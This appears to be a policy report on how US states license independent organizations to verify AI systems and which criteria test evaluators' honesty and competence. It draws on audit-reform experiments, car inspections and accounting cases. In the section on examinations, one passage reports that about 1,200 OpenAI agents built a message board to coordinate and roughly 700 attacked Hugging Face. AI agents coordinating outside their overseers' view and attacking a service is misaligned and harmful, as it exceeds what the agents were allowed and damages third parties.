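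Suppose that a dangerous chatbot gives its developer a 20% chance of having to pay $50 million in damages, and that the presumption would defeat three quarters of such claims. Verification would then save the developer an average of 0.20 × $50 million × 0.75 = $7.5 million. That is 20 times the $375,000 it would save the developer of a safer chatbot with a 1% chance of the same loss. A competent verifier would refuse to certify the dangerous chatbot, so a false pass would be worth $7.5 million to its developer, who could offer a lenient verifier a generous fee.

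People injured by the chatbot would lose most of their claims against the developer. The bill gives them no claim against the IVO and does not require the IVO to carry insurance. Revoking the IVO's license would not help them, because the presumption depends on whether the system was verified at the time of the injury.

The presumption addresses a problem with Nevada's license, which developers have no reason to use. It could also make systems safer if verifiers imposed strict requirements and developers met them to gain protection. That benefit depends on whether the attorney general can recognize a good verifier in advance. The more a certificate protects its holder from lawsuits, the stronger the evidence of competence a state should require before letting anyone issue it.

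### Connecticut's pilot program

Connecticut first enacted its pilot program in Public Act 26-15 (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) repealed and replaced the section that created it. The program will now run from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031, and the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five IVOs.

The application resembles Ohio's. For each risk, applicants propose a definition of the acceptable level, metrics and targets, and explain how they would check whether verified models continue to meet them. They also submit their audit methods, governance structure, staff qualifications, and policies on independence and conflicts of interest.

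Unlike Ohio's bill, the act does not specify what the department must find before approving an applicant. The department could approve five well-written applications without deciding whether the targets are strict enough. If more than five qualified organizations apply, the act gives no rule for choosing among them. The department must run the program within its available funds, and the act does not require it to hire anyone who understands AI.

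Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, describes Connecticut's scheme as one in which the state sets safety goals and independent experts work out how to test for them. The scheme's text gives the state a smaller role, because it names only broad harms to prevent, such as personal injury and data privacy harms, and leaves applicants to propose how much risk is acceptable. If developers can choose among five IVOs with different targets for the same risk, they have a reason to pick the one with the least strict target.

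The repealed version gave the department more control. According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), the department would have signed a memorandum of understanding with each IVO that defined the program's scope and set minimum verification standards. Under the replacement, the IVOs set these standards themselves. An analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026) calls the new provisions "substantially similar", but the state lost a chance to negotiate stricter targets before an IVO issued its first certificate.

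Unlike ISO/IEC 17021-1, the act explicitly covers changes to models. An IVO must have procedures for reassessing a verified model after a material change to its training data, deployment setting or intended use. The IVO can suspend the verification if necessary.

Verification has less legal force in Connecticut than it would under Ohio's bill, so a developer would gain much less from a false pass. A developer can present verification as evidence in a private lawsuit over personal injury or property damage, but only if the case concerns a harm within the approved scope. The act creates no presumption against liability, so a court can weigh the certificate against other evidence. The developer loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misrepresented material facts to the IVO or failed to make a required correction. It can never use verification as a defense against enforcement by the state.

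The commissioner of consumer protection may suspend or revoke an IVO's approval if its process is ineffective or misleading, or if the IVO turns out not to be independent. The commissioner may also do so if a model the IVO verified causes harm, but only when the harm reflects a material deficiency in the IVO's methods.

The department must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, using criteria from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. That is at most 15 months after the program starts, and the department first has to process applications. The evaluation may cover industry participation, the effectiveness of the verification standards, and whether the program met its targets for preventing harm. With five IVOs and perhaps a few dozen verified models, serious harms would probably be too rare by then to show which IVOs were reliable. The department could learn more by giving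 all five the same models to examine and comparing their findings.

### Virginia's study

As introduced, Virginia's SB 384 would have had the Virginia Information Technologies Agency license independent verification organizations, according to VPAP's *SB384* (2026). The legislature reduced the bill to a study and passed it by 84 votes to 14 in one chamber and 40 to 0 in the other. Fathom (2026) announced the governor's signature in April.

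The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs the Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The commission must consider the risks of AI systems used in the state, whether measurable metrics exist, current standards for reducing risk and the methods for judging whether they work, practices in other states, and the cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also examine whether licensing is feasible and which agency could manage it. The required topics do not include the supply of competent evaluators or the pressures on their honesty, though both affect whether a license would be worth having.

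The commission's report was due by November 1, 2026, but no published version is known. If the study leads to a licensing bill, the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider it in early 2027.

The choice of agency may be difficult. In October, a state watchdog warned that VITA was "falling short" in its oversight of AI (Mirshahi, 2026, *Virginia IT agency is ‘falling short’ in AI oversight, state watchdog warns*). It found that the state had unclear rules on AI and no guidance on assessing its risks. An agency without such guidance would have trouble judging an applicant's plan for measuring risk.

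## Choosing criteria that test for honesty

Most existing schemes ask an evaluator to describe how it handles conflicts of interest. A licensing body could require less, such as a signature, or much more, including control over who hires the evaluator. The table lists six options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Criterion | What it catches or prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed code of ethics | Applicants who refuse to sign | Anyone willing to sign and then break it |
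| Check of past convictions | People whom a court has already caught | Undetected dishonesty; new firms with no record |
| Disclosure of funding | Hidden backers; heavy dependence on one developer | Bias that everyone already knows about |
| Bans on interests and job moves | Shareholdings, side work, audits of a former employer | The evaluator's hope of being hired again |
| Pay that does not depend on the result | Bonuses for a favorable report | The evaluator's hope of being hired again |
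| Central payment and random assignment | A developer's power to reward or drop its evaluator | Bribes and careless work, unless someone checks |

### Codes of ethics and ethics examinations

A signed code is easy to collect and excludes almost nobody. It is mainly useful later, as a rule the licensing body can enforce. India's August 2025 rules for environmental auditors require an undertaking on conflicts of interest before every job (Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change, 2025). Under these rules, distorting or concealing facts is professional misconduct, for which the government can permanently bar an auditor.

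Accountants have cheated even on their ethics exams, which look like a more demanding test. In June 2022 the accounting firm Ernst & Young (EY) agreed to pay $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator. EY admitted that its auditors had cheated on exams for their accounting licenses and that it had withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators, according to the SEC's *Ernst & Young to Pay $100 Million Penalty for Employees Cheating* (2022). Almost 50 employees had shared answer keys to the ethics exam between 2017 and 2021, and hundreds more had cheated on continuing education courses, as Bloomberg's *EY Pays $100 Million SEC Fine Over CPA Ethics Exam Cheaters* reported. The cheating went back to 2012. It continued even though EY had disciplined staff over an earlier scheme and repeatedly warned the rest, according to NPR's *Accounting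 giant Ernst & Young admits its employees cheated on ethics exams* (2022).

Before fining EY, the SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019 over ethics violations, as Garg (2022) notes in *E&Y Is in Murky Waters After the SEC Fined It $100 Million*. In April 2024 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million because staff had shared answers to training tests.

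Passing an ethics exam shows at most that the candidate knew the rules that day, and it doesn't show even that if colleagues share the answers. The cheating at EY doesn't prove that its audits were dishonest, since the firm employs thousands of auditors. Its dealings with the SEC are better evidence about EY's honesty. The firm first suggested to the SEC that it had no current problem with cheating. It soon received a tip, investigated and found extensive cheating, but did not correct its answer, according to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Imposes Largest-Ever Audit-Firm Penalty in Exam-Cheating Case* (2022).

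That episode shows how a firm behaved when telling the truth would hurt it, which is what an honesty criterion needs to test. A licensing body could ask applicants to list earlier inquiries by regulators, what they told the regulators and whether they later corrected it. California lets accountants follow their own profession's rules in place of most of AB 1405, but it has no reason to treat their ethics exam as proof of honest reporting.

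### Past convictions

A conviction check keeps out some people the courts have already convicted. New York, which licenses private garages, gas stations and dealers to test vehicle emissions, gives an idea of how many it would miss. In 2010 the state revoked 66 licenses and suspended 109, according to *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013). That is about 1.5% of the 11,423 stations in the paper's data, and it takes less to lose a license than to be convicted of a crime.

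Cheating appears to be far more common than that. Bennett and colleagues cite estimates from California, Mexico and New York that inspectors fraudulently pass 20% to 50% of the cars that should fail. In Salt Lake City, undercover checks in 2001 caught nearly 10% of stations openly testing one car in place of another. These figures come from different places and an older kind of test, so they don't give an exact rate for New York. But even if they are several times too high, most of the stations that cheated would have had a clean record.

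A check on individuals has a further weakness, because honesty can depend on the workplace. Bennett and colleagues also cite research in which inspectors who changed jobs adopted the pass rate of their new station. Their personal records would have looked the same before and after the move. Many AI evaluation firms are so young that neither they nor their managers have had much time to build a record.

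### Disclosure of funding

Disclosing who pays the evaluator helps a buyer or regulator who doesn't know, but does little if they already know and can't act on it. In Gujarat, India, industrial plants openly chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues interviewed the regulator, the auditors and the plants for *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), and all agreed that the system produced unreliable information. The regulator therefore gave the reports only a cursory review.

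The amounts developers pay an evaluator are more informative than their names. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies it rated. Their ratings of the same company differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake. An AI licensing body could therefore ask what share of an evaluator's revenue comes from each developer, counting consulting, training courses and free computing as well as audit fees. This would identify an evaluator that depends on one developer for 60% of its income, even if it owns no shares in that developer.

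### Bans on interests and job moves

Under the Indian rules, auditors may not work for, do business with or be related to the owner of a project they audit. They also may not accept gifts, or audit a project if they have had a financial interest in it or wrote its environmental impact assessment. These bans are easy to state and fairly easy to check against company registers and employment records.

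Restrictions on former developer employees can also shrink a small profession, because many people who know how to test advanced AI models learned it while working for a developer. Keeping them off audits of their former employer for a year or two does little harm, since the evaluator can send someone else, but keeping them out of evaluation altogether would remove some of the best testers.

Bans usually cover ties between the evaluator and the company it examines, so they may not cover a third party that brings in the work. For example, an accuser called deepdelver alleges that the compliance company Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for them. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant gives an opinion on a company's data controls, were nearly identical, down to the grammatical errors. The accusations also cover ISO/IEC 27001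 certificates, according to IANS.

These are allegations. EY admitted the facts in its case, but Delve denies wrongdoing and says the supposedly fake evidence was templates for its customers, American Bazaar reported. Wemoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator cut ties with Delve and that customers' claims led to a class action. Neither event proves that any auditor issued an unearned report.

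An audit firm that got most of its clients through Delve's network would have a reason to please Delve, even if it had no ties to the clients themselves. A conflict-of-interest rule should therefore also cover ties to companies that refer clients or prepare the evidence. A licensing body that collected reports could also search them for copied text with ordinary software, though California's agency would have to request the reports first.

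### Fixed fees for car inspectors

Some schemes ban pay that depends on the result, as California's SB 813 does for IVOs. New York's emissions program shows the limits of such a rule. The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, whether the car passes or fails. But a station that fails a car risks losing the customer. Bennett and colleagues found that owners were 11% less likely to return the next year after a failed test. Many stations also sell repairs, which can be worth far more than the test.

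Bennett and colleagues analyzed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations with more rivals nearby passed a larger share of cars. Each additional rival within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a rise of 0.07 percentage points in the pass rate. Since about 7% of cars failed, each additional rival meant that stations passed roughly one more of every 100 cars that should have failed. The effect was slightly larger after the researchers accounted for the neighborhood and the car's make, model, age and mileage.

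The researchers could not see the cheating itself, so they looked for patterns that honest testing would not produce:

- Stations that test only their own fleet, such as those of city governments and utilities, have no customers to lose. They did not become more lenient when they had more neighbors.
- The effect was larger for cars whose tests are easiest to manipulate. A mechanic can erase a car's stored fault data just before the test, and the rules tolerate more missing data in cars built before 2001.
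- New stations, which still had to win customers, responded to competition with more leniency than established ones.

Together, these patterns make leniency a much better explanation than cars being in better condition in busy areas. But the effect of each rival is small, so competition for customers probably explains only part of the cheating.

Sweden regulates its car inspection market heavily, with rules intended to reduce the incentive to cheat. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and still found that stations facing strong competition were more lenient toward their customers.

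A ban on pay that depends on the result is still worth having, because a bonus for a pass is close to a bribe. A licensing body could also require payment before the work starts, so that a developer can't withhold the fee after seeing a draft. New York's attorney general obtained a similar commitment from credit rating agencies in 2008. A multi-year contract that the developer can't cancel without the licensing body's consent would at least delay a switch to a more lenient evaluator.

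### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on payment and assignment comes from an experiment Duflo and colleagues ran with Gujarat's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010. Since 1996, the state had required plants with high pollution potential to commission an annual audit. The auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

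The old system set many criteria for auditors. Each team of four needed degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, and had to be recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and its firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose certification. But the plants chose and paid the auditors. An honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, while plants reported paying about $480 on average, and a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Many auditors evidently saved money by skipping some measurements.

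The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half at random for a reformed system with four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. **Central payment.** Auditors received a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that this could happen.
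4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks earned about $1,050 per audit. The next quarter earned $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

The other plants continued under the old rules. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced measurements at a sample of these plants, so the researchers could compare the readings from both groups of auditors with independent ones.

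| Readings within the legal limit, late in year two | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by roughly 80%. The auditors' readings under the old system also clustered just below the limit, where a plant looks compliant without looking suspiciously clean. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of back-checks. The reform reduced the auditors' share to 39%, but back-checks at the reformed plants found only 14% in that range, so some false reporting continued.

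Some audit firms worked under the original and reformed rules at the same time. Under the reformed rules, the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit. This matters for honesty criteria because a licensing body that examined the firm's character, qualifications or record would have reached the same verdict under either set of rules, although the firm's reports were much less truthful under the original ones.

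### The change in pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed plants. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% reduction. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group contributed to the result, and the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings.

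The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement. They had the most to fear from the regulator, which threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to one and a half times the limit. Honest reports changed behavior only where a plant expected the regulator to act on them. An honest AI evaluator would likewise have little effect on a developer that faced no consequences for a bad report.

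### What the experiment cannot separate

The reform introduced its four parts together, and the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore cannot show how much random assignment would achieve without back-checks, or how much central payment would achieve without either. A state that copied only the assignment rule could not assume it would get the same 80% reduction.

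Duflo and colleagues argue that higher fees, back-checks and random assignment depend on one another. An auditor whose work nobody checks can collect a higher fee without doing the measurements, or take a bribe from the plant. If back-checks are the only change, the plant can still hire an auditor known for leniency. If the fee is too low, randomly assigned auditors still gain by skipping the measurements.

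There is some evidence on individual parts of the reform, but it is weaker because it doesn't come from random selection. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when pay for accuracy began, with no comparable change at the other plants. Auditors working under the old rules also reported more accurately after a surprise back-check at one of their plants. Both findings suggest that checking matters at least as much as who pays, and that a licensing body with little money should not spend all of it on assigning evaluators.

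The blogger gulzar05 (2015) criticized the experiment for comparing the reform with an extremely bad system. The blogger found it unsurprising that auditors do better when the audited plant neither chooses nor pays them, and noted that some Indian states already assigned auditors at random for small public works. The criticism is fair about the size of the effect, since a similar reform would remove less false reporting if AI evaluators already report most faults. It is less convincing as a reason to ignore the experiment, because developers choose and pay their evaluators under nearly all the AI schemes, and the legislators who wrote those schemes apparently did not find the alternative obvious.

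The larger difference is that chimney measurements are easier to repeat than AI evaluations. A second laboratory can sample the same chimney two weeks later and expect a similar reading. An AI evaluator may find a fault through weeks of improvised questioning, and another competent evaluator may miss it without either being dishonest. Back-checks of AI audits would therefore work best for tests that someone can repeat on a saved version of the model.

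### From the experiment to Indian law

After the study, Gujarat's regulator adopted random allocation and predetermined fees, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors across the state, so neither auditors nor officials can influence who audits which plant. Plants pay a fixed amount for the audit, according to J-PAL. Assigning auditors this way was therefore practical enough to outlast the researchers' involvement. J-PAL gives no measurement of how truthful the reports have been since then.

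Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the experiment cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

India's national rules of 2025 also require random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines and give a central agency a general duty to monitor auditors' performance. They also list audits assigned by a project's owner among an auditor's tasks, without explaining how this fits with random assignment. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that gaps in transparency and in the division of authority could undermine auditors' credibility.

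### Whether assignment weakens the incentive to be good

Developers could object that random assignment removes their reason to look for a good evaluator and evaluators' reason to become one. A developer that wants to find dangerous faults before release will pay more for an evaluator that finds them. Under random assignment, excellent and mediocre evaluators get the same work at the same fee.

Some evidence supports this. Duflo and colleagues found signs that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more even in Gujarat's old market. Customer choice also brought benefits in Sweden. Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018) found that competition lengthened stations' opening hours. The end of the state monopoly also brought stations closer to car owners, a gain worth about 100 kronor to the average owner.

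But competition gives customers more of what they want. Car owners wanted convenient inspection stations and a passing result, and they got more of both. A developer may want a thorough search for faults for its own engineers and a favorable report for everyone else, and it can buy the two separately. The objection therefore applies mainly to private testing, which a licensing scheme can leave unregulated. A developer could still hire any laboratory to look for faults, but only an assigned evaluator could issue the certificate that has legal effect.

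The licensing body can also give evaluators the incentive that the developer no longer provides. In the second year of the Gujarat experiment, accurate auditors earned 50% more than the least accurate ones. An AI scheme could give more assignments to evaluators whose findings hold up on a second examination, and fewer to those who miss faults that others find. This requires the licensing body to check evaluators' work, and the objection is much stronger if it can't tell good work from bad.

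The body could assign evaluators at random and still account for expertise by drawing only from those who are qualified for the risk in question and have no conflicts of interest. Learning how a developer's systems work takes time, so each assignment should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for financial auditors for the same reason. If only two or three evaluators are qualified, though, a random draw changes little, and each of them may already sell other services to the developer.

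A voluntary scheme has a harder problem, because a developer that dislikes its assigned evaluator can withdraw. Even in Gujarat, where the audit was compulsory, about 30% of plants filed no report in a given year. California, Connecticut and Ohio would have to make the certificate valuable enough for developers to accept an evaluator they didn't choose. They would also have to record withdrawals after assignment, since otherwise a developer could keep applying until it drew a lenient evaluator.

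California's agency may need new legislation to go this far, since SB 813 lets IVOs charge the companies they assess. It could still use its present powers to require evaluators to disclose how much each developer pays them, report every audit that a client ends early, and keep their test records so that others can repeat the work.

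## Choosing criteria that test for competence

Random assignment and a fair fee remove some of an evaluator's reasons to hide faults, but they don't make an evaluator better at finding them. To test for competence, a licensing body has to decide whether to examine individuals, their methods or the firms they work for, and what proof to accept, from a university degree to an audit that its own staff observe.

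### Certifying people, methods or firms

In its 2025 roadmap, the UK government gave priority to people, as much to build a market as to keep out incompetent evaluators.

Certificates for individuals let a firm show clients that it employs qualified people, and they give newcomers a recognizable way into the field. A profession can start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills its members need, and add examinations later. The government's example is the UK Cyber Security Council, which has a common standard for people in cybersecurity and recognizes specialisms within it. For AI, the government suggested starting with auditors, because auditing is more mature than most other kinds of AI assurance. The main drawback is that certification depends on good courses and qualifications, which AI assurance mostly lacks, so the government thought it might be premature to set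 up a regulated professional body.

Certifying a method means checking one process, such as a test for bias, so that clients know what they are buying. But evaluators often combine several methods to suit a client, and a certificate for each method doesn't show that the combination makes sense. Certification is also slow. The government cites a 2021 survey about the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many firms stayed out because of the cost. By the time an AI evaluator got its certificate, developers might have replaced the models it designed the method for.

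Accrediting firms is difficult because evaluators offer such different services that few requirements fit them all. The government thought the most feasible approach for now was accredited certification of a firm's management system. This verifies that the firm delivers a consistent service, but a consistent firm can still miss the same faults every time.

Even if Britain is right to start with individual testers, a licensing body can't rely on their certificates alone. A skilled tester will find little if the employer allows two days for a job that needs three weeks, or if the contract gives no access to the model. California's agency has to judge organizations anyway, because SB 813 has it designate organizations.

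### Britain's progress since the roadmap

In June 2026 the government launched a consortium, led by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, to prepare for an AI assurance profession. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, and the consortium will run for an initial year. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what it should produce in that year, including a skills framework, a voluntary code of ethics with a registration process, and requirements on the information that evaluators need from their clients. The consortium will also consider whether the profession should eventually use certification or registration. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) names AI auditing as the likely starting point for certification.

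By September 2026 the consortium was still working on the code and the framework. techUK's *One year on* (2026) noted that the field still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to set standards. The National Physical Laboratory had launched a Centre for AI Measurement to make different evaluators' results easier to compare. In *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, O'Sullivan (2026) reported that Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, said career routes in AI assurance were "still developing".

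A year after the roadmap, the consortium had not produced a credential that a licensing body could ask for. If the consortium keeps to its schedule, the skills framework will appear around June 2027, about six months before California's agency has to publish its criteria.

It is also unclear who should issue the credential. For *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) interviewed 15 people who work in AI assurance, evaluation, standards or training. Many of them suggested that their own organization was best placed to certify others. Some members of the British consortium have a similar interest. BSI, for example, already sells AI training and certification.

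### Four kinds of proof

Whichever option it chooses, a licensing body needs evidence from applicants. The table compares the four most common kinds.

| Proof | Cost | How fast it goes out of date in AI | Whom it shuts out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrees and years of experience | Little to check; years for the applicant to acquire | Slowly for statistics and programming, quickly for ways of testing models | Self-taught testers and newcomers |
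| Courses and examinations | Fees and study time; someone has to keep the questions current | Perhaps within a year or two | Small groups without a training budget |
| Review of written methods | Expert time; months if it leads to a formal certificate | Whenever the evaluator changes its methods | Groups that improvise or have nobody to write procedures |
| Watched work | Days of expert time for each visit | Slowly, if the licensing body repeats it | Evaluators without a client who agrees to it |

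No single degree covers the work of an AI evaluator. Research by the UK government and the Alan Turing Institute found that all AI auditors need to know about risks, law, ethics and the client's sector. Auditors who examine models also need deeper technical knowledge, while those who examine a company's governance need more skill in leadership and strategy. A licensing body could require this mix across a team, as ISO/IEC 42006 partly does.

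Experience requirements can exclude competent people in a field this young. A rule that asks for five years of auditing would admit an IT auditor with 15 years' experience who has never tested a model, but reject a graduate student who has spent two years finding ways around chatbots' safety rules and has never worked as an auditor.

**Courses and examinations.** Examinations are fairer to newcomers, since anyone who can pay may sit them. ICAEW's *Where will AI assurance skills come from?* reports that some AI auditors already hold ISO/IEC 42001 lead auditor certificates. But the British research found that evaluators mostly train their auditors in-house, because outside courses are expensive and have little practical use.

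Buyers also have trouble telling a demanding certificate from an easy one. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that some certificates "just look nice" while others imply real ability. Another said that many experienced people didn't need one. If those people don't get certified, a certificate could mark its holder as a beginner. A certificate can even do harm if someone with general training assumes it qualifies them to assess, for example, an AI system in a hospital.

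Exams also go out of date quickly, because AI systems and the laws change. O'Sullivan reported that in July 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents began communicating with one another through a message board they had built, and roughly 700 of them attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Someone who passed an exam in 2024 on testing a single chatbot had probably never studied how to test groups of agents for this kind of behavior.

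Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks for different specialisms, and one of their interviewees suggested different levels for newcomers and experienced people. With separate tracks, an examining body could rewrite the questions on AI agents without changing those on law, and a small research group could qualify for only the tests it performs.

**Written methods.** Reviewing an evaluator's methods can expose a bad test before anyone relies on it. A reviewer might notice, for example, that an evaluator measures a hiring system's overall accuracy but doesn't compare its error rates for men and women. Such reviews matter because as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm, according to a World Privacy Forum report cited in the British roadmap.

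But a consultant can write a good document that the people doing the tests may not follow. The review also favors methods that are easy to write down. A five-person university group that finds faults by trying one idea after another may have only rough notes to submit. The licensing body could accept a short description of how the group chooses what to try, records its attempts and confirms a finding. It should also let evaluators change their methods without new approval, as Ohio's bill would.

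A witnessed audit, in which observers watch an applicant work, shows what people do as well as what they know. It is expensive because the observers need to be experts too. It also requires a client who will let the observers in, which puts new firms at a disadvantage. Research groups often test public models without any client, so a licensing body could admit them by watching them do this for a day or two.

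### The 150-hour rule for accountants

American accountants provide the best evidence on longer education requirements. To become a certified public accountant (CPA), a candidate used to need 120 semester hours of college, which usually takes four years. Florida raised this to 150 hours, about five years, in 1983, and by 2016 all 54 American licensing jurisdictions had the same requirement. The accountants' institute, the AICPA, argued that the extra year would improve the quality of audits.

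*Occupational Licensing and Accountant Quality* (Barrios, 2021) compares universities in states that had adopted the rule with those in states that had not yet adopted it. After adoption, the number of first-time CPA exam candidates fell by 15%. The rule deterred weak candidates, who fail all four parts of the exam in one sitting, but also strong ones, who pass all four. Barrios suggests that strong candidates may give up more by studying for an extra year because they have better alternatives.

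Losing strong candidates might be acceptable if the rule made the remaining ones better. To check whether it did, Barrios collected online résumés from more than 23,000 CPAs in 11 states. Those who qualified under the rule were not promoted faster, did not become partners sooner and did not stay longer with their firms than other CPAs, and they left public accounting at about the same rate. The job descriptions in their résumés were no more complex and slightly shorter, although supporters had said the rule would improve communication skills.

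Promotion and tenure are indirect measures of quality. An accountant might win promotion by pleasing clients, which is not what an honest auditor should do. Barrios replies that both measures are correlated with better audit outcomes across states. People also write their own résumés and may leave out failures. Because of these limits, the study's failure to find an improvement doesn't prove that there was none.

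The rule also let candidates choose much of what they studied in the extra year, so they could meet it with a master's degree in accounting or with unrelated undergraduate courses. The result is therefore evidence against requiring more education in general, but weaker evidence about requiring a particular skill. CPAs with master's degrees did advance faster, but they may have been more able or ambitious from the start.

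*Occupational Licensing and Minority Participation in Professional Labor* (Sutherland, 2023) found that the decline in entry was 13% greater among minority candidates. Evidence on parents' incomes and financial aid suggests that the expense of the additional year caused the difference.

An AI licensing body risks adopting a criterion that reduces the number of evaluators without raising the share who are reliable. In the earlier example, 60 of 100 applicants were reliable and 40 were not. If a new degree requirement deterred 15% of each group, 51 reliable and 34 unreliable applicants would remain. The reliable share would still be 60%, but there would be 15 fewer evaluators to choose from.

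### Training and experience in factory audits

Factory audits provide more direct evidence, because researchers can see what the auditors reported. Many international brands hire auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on child labor, working hours, wages and safety. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) covers 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009.

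The average audit reported 6.5 violations. The researchers compared audits of the same factory by different teams, and accounted for the year, the size of the team and how often auditors had visited before.

| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| One more course in auditing skills | 2% more |
| Five years of service with the company instead of one | About 20% more |
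| A team member with a graduate degree | No significant difference |
| Training in a particular certification standard | No significant difference |
| An auditor who has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The factory or its agent pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team of women, or of women and men, instead of only men | 6% or 7% more |

The figures for courses and service refer to the team member with the most. The 20% comes from the study's formula for length of service, in which the benefit shrinks each year and disappears after about nine years.

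The most useful result for licensing is the difference between kinds of training. Auditors who had taken courses in practical skills, such as how to spot a manipulated payroll, reported more violations. Training in the protocols of a certification standard such as SA8000, which covers working conditions, made no detectable difference. A course on the clauses of ISO/IEC 42001 resembles this protocol training. Practical training for AI evaluators would teach them how to find faults that a model doesn't show in ordinary use.

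Nearly all the auditors in the study had a bachelor's degree, so it could not test whether having one mattered. It found only that adding a graduate degree had no clear effect. AI evaluation may depend more on advanced technical knowledge than factory inspection does.

Auditors' general experience helped, but familiarity with a particular factory did not. Returning auditors may look for the same problems as last time or become friendly with the managers. This complicates the case for giving AI evaluators long assignments. A sensible compromise is to keep the same firm for several years but regularly change the people it sends. Short and colleagues recommend that kind of rotation.

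Payment mattered about as much as four training courses. If a licensing body required more training but let developers pay their evaluators directly, the loss in honesty could offset much of the gain in competence.

The study has limits as evidence of cause and effect because the company did not assign auditors at random, although it said it chose them by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. The data also come from a single company. But its auditors had little say in which factories they saw, so it seems unlikely that the trained ones went to the worst factories.

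### Why more violations do not always mean a better audit

Short and colleagues did not know how many violations each factory really had. A higher count could mean that the auditors found problems others had missed, or that they reported trivial matters or made mistakes. Earlier research on government inspectors suggests that beginners tend to cite everything because they don't yet know which violations are dangerous. With more experience, they may cite fewer violations and judge better.

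Suppose a factory has ten violations. One auditor reports seven, all of them real. Another reports nine, of which five are real. The second auditor has the higher count but missed more violations and wrongly accused the factory of four.

A count also doesn't reflect how serious each violation is. In the study, a locked emergency exit and a lack of first-aid supplies each counted as one. In 2012, a fire killed hundreds of workers at a Pakistani factory that auditors had certified to SA8000 only weeks before. Some of the workers were trapped behind locked exits and barred windows. Correctly reporting one more violation there could have mattered more than reporting dozens elsewhere.

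The count is still informative, because commercial pressure mostly pushes auditors to report too little. So when trained teams report more, they are more likely to be detecting more real problems than making false accusations. But if an AI licensing body rewarded evaluators for the number of faults they report, evaluators could easily pad their reports with minor ones, such as a chatbot's wrong dates and clumsy sentences. To measure both missed faults and false alarms, the body would need to test evaluators on systems whose faults it already knows.

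### An applicant with excellent credentials

Two hypothetical applicants seek a licence to evaluate AI systems. The first is a firm whose partners have doctorates in machine learning and ten years of experience in IT auditing. All its staff have passed an exam on AI auditing, and its written method runs to 80 pages. It has examined 30 AI systems and has never reported a serious fault. The second is a four-person research group. Its members have degrees in computer science and have found serious faults in several public models, but they have no auditing experience, certificates or formal procedures.

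| Proof the licensing body requires | Firm | Research group |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant degrees | Admitted | Admitted |
| Five years of auditing | Admitted | Refused |
| Examination on AI auditing | Admitted | Refused until its members pass |
| Detailed written method | Admitted | Refused |
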